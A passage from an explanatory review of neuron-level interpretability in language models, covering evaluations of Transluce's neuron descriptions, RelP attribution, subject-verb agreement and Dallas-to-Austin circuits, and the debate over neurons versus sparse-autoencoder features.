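On this test Transluce's descriptions did worse than two much cheaper kinds of description, neither of which requires exemplars. The first kind comes from the neuron's output vector v. Multiplying v, after a rescaling step, by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens gives

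w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The largest entries belong to the tokens that the neuron promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses most. An explainer then writes a description from the top and bottom 50 tokens. For the second kind, the researchers fixed the neuron at a high activation on 32 random prompts and gave the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

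These descriptions did clearly worse on the input test, passing 71% and 74% of the time, so neither source of evidence can replace the other. Across the models in the study, descriptions that combined exemplars with both kinds of output evidence generally did best, although Transluce's did slightly better on the input test. Even the better methods reached only 45% to 50% on the output test for units in MLP layers, perhaps because a single MLP unit changes the residual stream too little to have an obvious effect on the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call this test fairly noisy, and they did not separate the concepts that a unit promotes from those it suppresses. That distinction matters for Llama's neurons, which can do either depending on their polarity.

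Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is a clear example of this gap. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers assume. They found that this neuron adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts: a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of the neuron does not mention "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its contribution to the output is the same in both cases.

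This gap affects some uses of Monitor more than others. To switch off a neuron that is causing an error, as in the Bible-verse experiment, a user mainly needs to know when it is active, which Transluce's descriptions cover. Amplifying a neuron adds its output vector where the neuron would normally be inactive, so the user needs to know what that vector does. Attribution mode helps to find neurons that affect an output, but the descriptions it displays are still about inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using information about both inputs and outputs, and could steer open-weight models about as well as with trained methods.

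Newer tests also check whether a description captures enough of a neuron's behaviour to replace it. Tigges and colleagues switched off neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and replaced their strong activations with ones that a model simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% as much damage as the best possible replacement would have. AI agents wrote those descriptions after running experiments on each neuron, so the result does not carry over to Transluce's database.

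The difference between detecting a concept and causing an output also limits what researchers can conclude from Monitor without intervening on the model. Dasdan and colleagues recorded the neurons that Monitor listed while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 54 moral questions. Of these questions, 31 were versions of the trolley problem, in which the model must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions that matched the researchers' rule for ethics-related content. The first such neuron typically ranked third for trolley problems and ninth for the other questions.

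Dasdan and colleagues warn against reading the 5% as a sign that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers. Neurons with medical or legal descriptions could carry the information that decides a medical or legal dilemma, and a neuron with an ethical description might have no effect on the verdict. The researchers therefore treat a description as evidence of what a neuron responds to, not of its role in the model's judgements, which has to be tested by changing the neuron's activation and measuring the verdict.

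## The argument for neurons over sparse-autoencoder features

### The case in 2024

Transluce at first made only a modest case for neurons. Choi and colleagues reported that neuron descriptions were already useful for understanding the model, and that working with neurons avoided having to train SAEs. Their pipeline can describe either neurons or SAE features. They did not argue that neurons were better, and left the question of which units suit which tasks to later research.

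Choi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, one possible advantage of looking at neurons that mix concepts. Some "Bible" neurons also fire on unrelated text, which may have contributed to the model's mistake in comparing 9.8 and 9.11. If superposition is the cause, someone who inspects such a neuron can see where two concepts overlap. An SAE is designed to separate concepts that share neurons, so a list of its units might show both concepts but not the overlap that causes the error.

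Transluce also admitted that its descriptions cover what a model represents but not how it reaches a decision. To study how a model decides, researchers trace circuits, the units involved in a task and the links between them. Most researchers who traced circuits in fine detail used learned units because they believed a circuit of neurons would be too large or too confusing. In 2026 Transluce challenged the belief that it would be too large.

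### Activations and outputs

Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, argue that earlier studies put neurons at a disadvantage. Those studies compared SAE features with the individual entries of an MLP block's output, whereas Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations.

In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP block has 14,336 activations but only 4,096 output entries, and every output entry is a weighted sum of all the activations. The activations form a privileged basis, meaning the architecture gives each entry its own role. The model applies the SiLU function and the multiplication to each neuron separately, so mixing neurons before that step would change the result.

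The output entries have no such role. If an engineer rotated the coordinates of the residual stream and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it, the model would make the same predictions with different numbers in the output entries.

This difference can greatly affect the size of a circuit. Suppose one neuron detects that the subject of a sentence is plural. The vector it adds to the residual stream is nonzero in nearly all 4,096 entries. A circuit made of output entries would need most of them to pass on what that one neuron detected.

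### Measuring a circuit

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement. The model should give "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars". The benchmark has four sets of such pairs, each built from a template. For each set, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured m again. They then did the reverse, fixing the circuit's units and leaving the rest alone. This gives two quantities:

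faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(full) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(full) − m(none)]

Here m(full) comes from the unmodified model and m(none) from the model with all the units fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite its name, lower completeness is better, because completeness measures how much of the task the model can still do without the circuit.

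Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the other units alone give 1.4, its completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1.

### Choosing neurons with RelP

Testing every possible circuit would take too long, so the researchers ranked units by attribution and kept the highest-ranked ones. A common method, Integrated Gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, and averages the gradient along the way. In this study, it took ten backward passes through the model, and its estimates can be noisy in deep models.

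RelP, short for relevance patching, needs one pass. Like Monitor's attribution mode, it multiplies an activation, or the difference between two activations, by a gradient. However, it takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model, which holds three things constant at their values for the current input:

- the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones
- the factor that rescales the state before each block
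- the σ part of the SiLU function.

Everything in the copy is then linear except the multiplication inside each neuron. With s for the constant σ value, a neuron's activation is

activation = s × (w₁·z) × (w₂·z)

Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives that factor credit for the whole activation, so the two credits add up to twice the activation. If w₁·z is 3 and w₂·z is 2, the activation is about 5.7 but the credits total 11.4. RelP halves the gradient at this step so that the credits add up to the activation. Without this correction, the credit would double every time a path passed through an MLP block.

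Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only for the ranking and tested the resulting circuits on the original model. Another group discovered the method at about the same time and called it RelP, a name Arora and colleagues adopted. On a separate benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP only matched the best existing method, with an average error of 0.08.

### Neuron circuits as small as SAE circuits

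The main test used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for that model. With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output entries, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP eliminated this size difference. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each token position.

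When the method had no paired sentences to work from, neurons in two of Google's Gemma 2 models again gave far smaller circuits than output entries did, and came close to the SAEs.

The setup favoured the SAEs in one respect, because an SAE circuit could include the SAE's error term as if it were an ordinary unit. A small and faithful SAE circuit could therefore depend partly on something that nobody can interpret.

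The links between neurons are much less compact. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A person could look through 200 neurons in a day or two, but not 100,000 links.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues next looked at the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced these steps in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, learned units that imitate MLP blocks and can write to several later layers.

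For each of 50 such questions, the Transluce team kept every neuron that received at least 0.5% of the total attribution for the five highest-scoring next tokens, except 12 it excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The team then used the 2024 descriptions to pick 23 with especially clear meanings and sorted them into six groups, which match those in the earlier study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

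The team tested each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by values between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when the team suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model still named a capital, but of another state.

By changing a single neuron in layer 23, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the 50 questions. Transluce's description of the neuron's negative side is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

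The experiment shows that the descriptions can lead researchers to neurons that matter, and steering provides evidence about the neurons' effects on outputs, which the descriptions lack. The experiment is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is understandable. The 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the team chose them because their descriptions made sense. The team also knew from the earlier study which groups to expect. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that it needs better descriptions and a principled way of grouping neurons.

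### Sparse is not the same as interpretable

A basis is sparse in this sense if a few of its units can account for a behaviour, and interpretable if people can understand what those units do. The agreement test measured only sparsity, and Arora and colleagues concede that neurons tend to be less interpretable than SAE features. In their abstract for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, they claim that neurons are as sparse as SAE units, but only that "not all" neuron-based representations are uninterpretable.

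Their own analysis of an agreement circuit shows the difference. They looked up the neurons in Transluce's database, then read the exemplars for some. Three of the most important neurons are below, with shortened database descriptions.

| Neuron and polarity | Database description | What the exemplars show |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, 11158, positive | Occurrences of "it" and "may" | The English pronoun "it" |
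| Layer 19, 12056, negative | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English, such as "they" |
| Layer 17, 4140, positive | Words indicating qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |

All three neurons have something to do with singular and plural, but someone who had only the database would probably miss this for the last two. The problem is at least partly in the descriptions rather than the neurons, because a person found a simple pattern in the same kind of evidence the explainer used.

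### The reply from the SAE side

Someone could accept all the results about size and still prefer SAE features to neurons. SAEs are meant to find units that people can understand, and a circuit of 200 neurons with mixed meanings may explain less than a circuit of 200 clear features. Liu and colleagues, who gave each neuron several descriptions, object that a single description of a polysemantic neuron tends to be vague, which makes a list of such descriptions hard to use.

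Grammatical number is also an easy case for neurons. It matters in almost every sentence, so training is likely to produce neurons dedicated to it. Superposition should be more of a problem for rare concepts, such as Arabic script, which Bricken and colleagues found with an SAE but not in any single neuron. A fairer test would include many rare concepts.

Arora and colleagues also left transcoders out of the agreement test, although these are the closest learned alternative to neurons. They reply that recent work on cross-layer transcoders had likewise not tried the same tracing method on plain neurons, so nobody knew how much the learned units added.

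Transluce also points out that SAE units have faults. A single concept can be split across several narrow units, and a general unit can fail to fire in cases that a more specific unit partly covers. Transluce recommends finding out how useful neurons are before training an SAE. This is a sensible default for a researcher with limited computing power, but it doesn't show that neurons will be enough.

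### Do neurons mix unrelated things?

The strongest challenge to the usual view of neurons came from the company Goodfire in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had started OpenAI's 2023 project to describe neurons, which found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer model, about 90% of neuron polarities have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

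On this account, much of what looks like a random mixture results from a neuron gradually starting to detect related things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% estimate depends on what a researcher counts as one job and on how many weak activations they include. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The estimate is therefore not comparable with the 1.7% figure, which came from an older model and a different test.

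Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron adds to the model's state instead of what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the evidence that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because a neuron can add the same concept in very different contexts, as the "John" neuron does.

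Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers the objection that neurons in different layers might use different codes, which would make them hard to compare. Another objection is that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. They confirmed that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them individually.

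The practical results are more mixed. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons have a clearer advantage for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Each neuron has a counterpart in the other version, so researchers don't need to train a new SAE and match up its units. Shone and Dunlap found that such comparisons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

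### How many neurons does a model need?

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested sparsity on ordinary prediction instead of a single grammatical task. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP blocks consist of many smaller networks called experts. Only a few experts run for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of those experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

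They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports Transluce's method of describing neurons from their most extreme activations, since the weaker activations it ignores may matter little. However, Transluce's exemplars come from the very top of the range and may not be typical of the top 3%.

The 92.2% figure comes from one mixture-of-experts model, and the model's design contributes to it. The model routes each token to only some of its experts, which excludes most of its neurons before the researchers remove any. The test also left intact an extra expert that is active for every token.

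Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured the share of neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which are not divided into experts, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

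Even the lower figure is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Because larger models have more neurons, the number needed per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. For a model with as many neurons as Llama-3.1-8B, 21.5% would be almost 99,000 neurons per token.

This number is consistent with the 200 neurons in the agreement circuits, because those circuits only had to account for a choice between two verb forms, while the neurons in the later study had to preserve the model's predictions in general. In practice, researchers can hope to read the neurons behind one narrow choice, but they would need automated help to follow everything a large model does at even a single token.

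Average loss can also hide failures that matter. Removing a set of neurons that is essential for a rare behaviour but unimportant for nearly all text would barely change the average. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong author testingthewaters (2026) welcomed Goodfire's work but pointed out that researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data. The agreement sentences and the loss on ordinary text don't test whether neurons are good units for that purpose.
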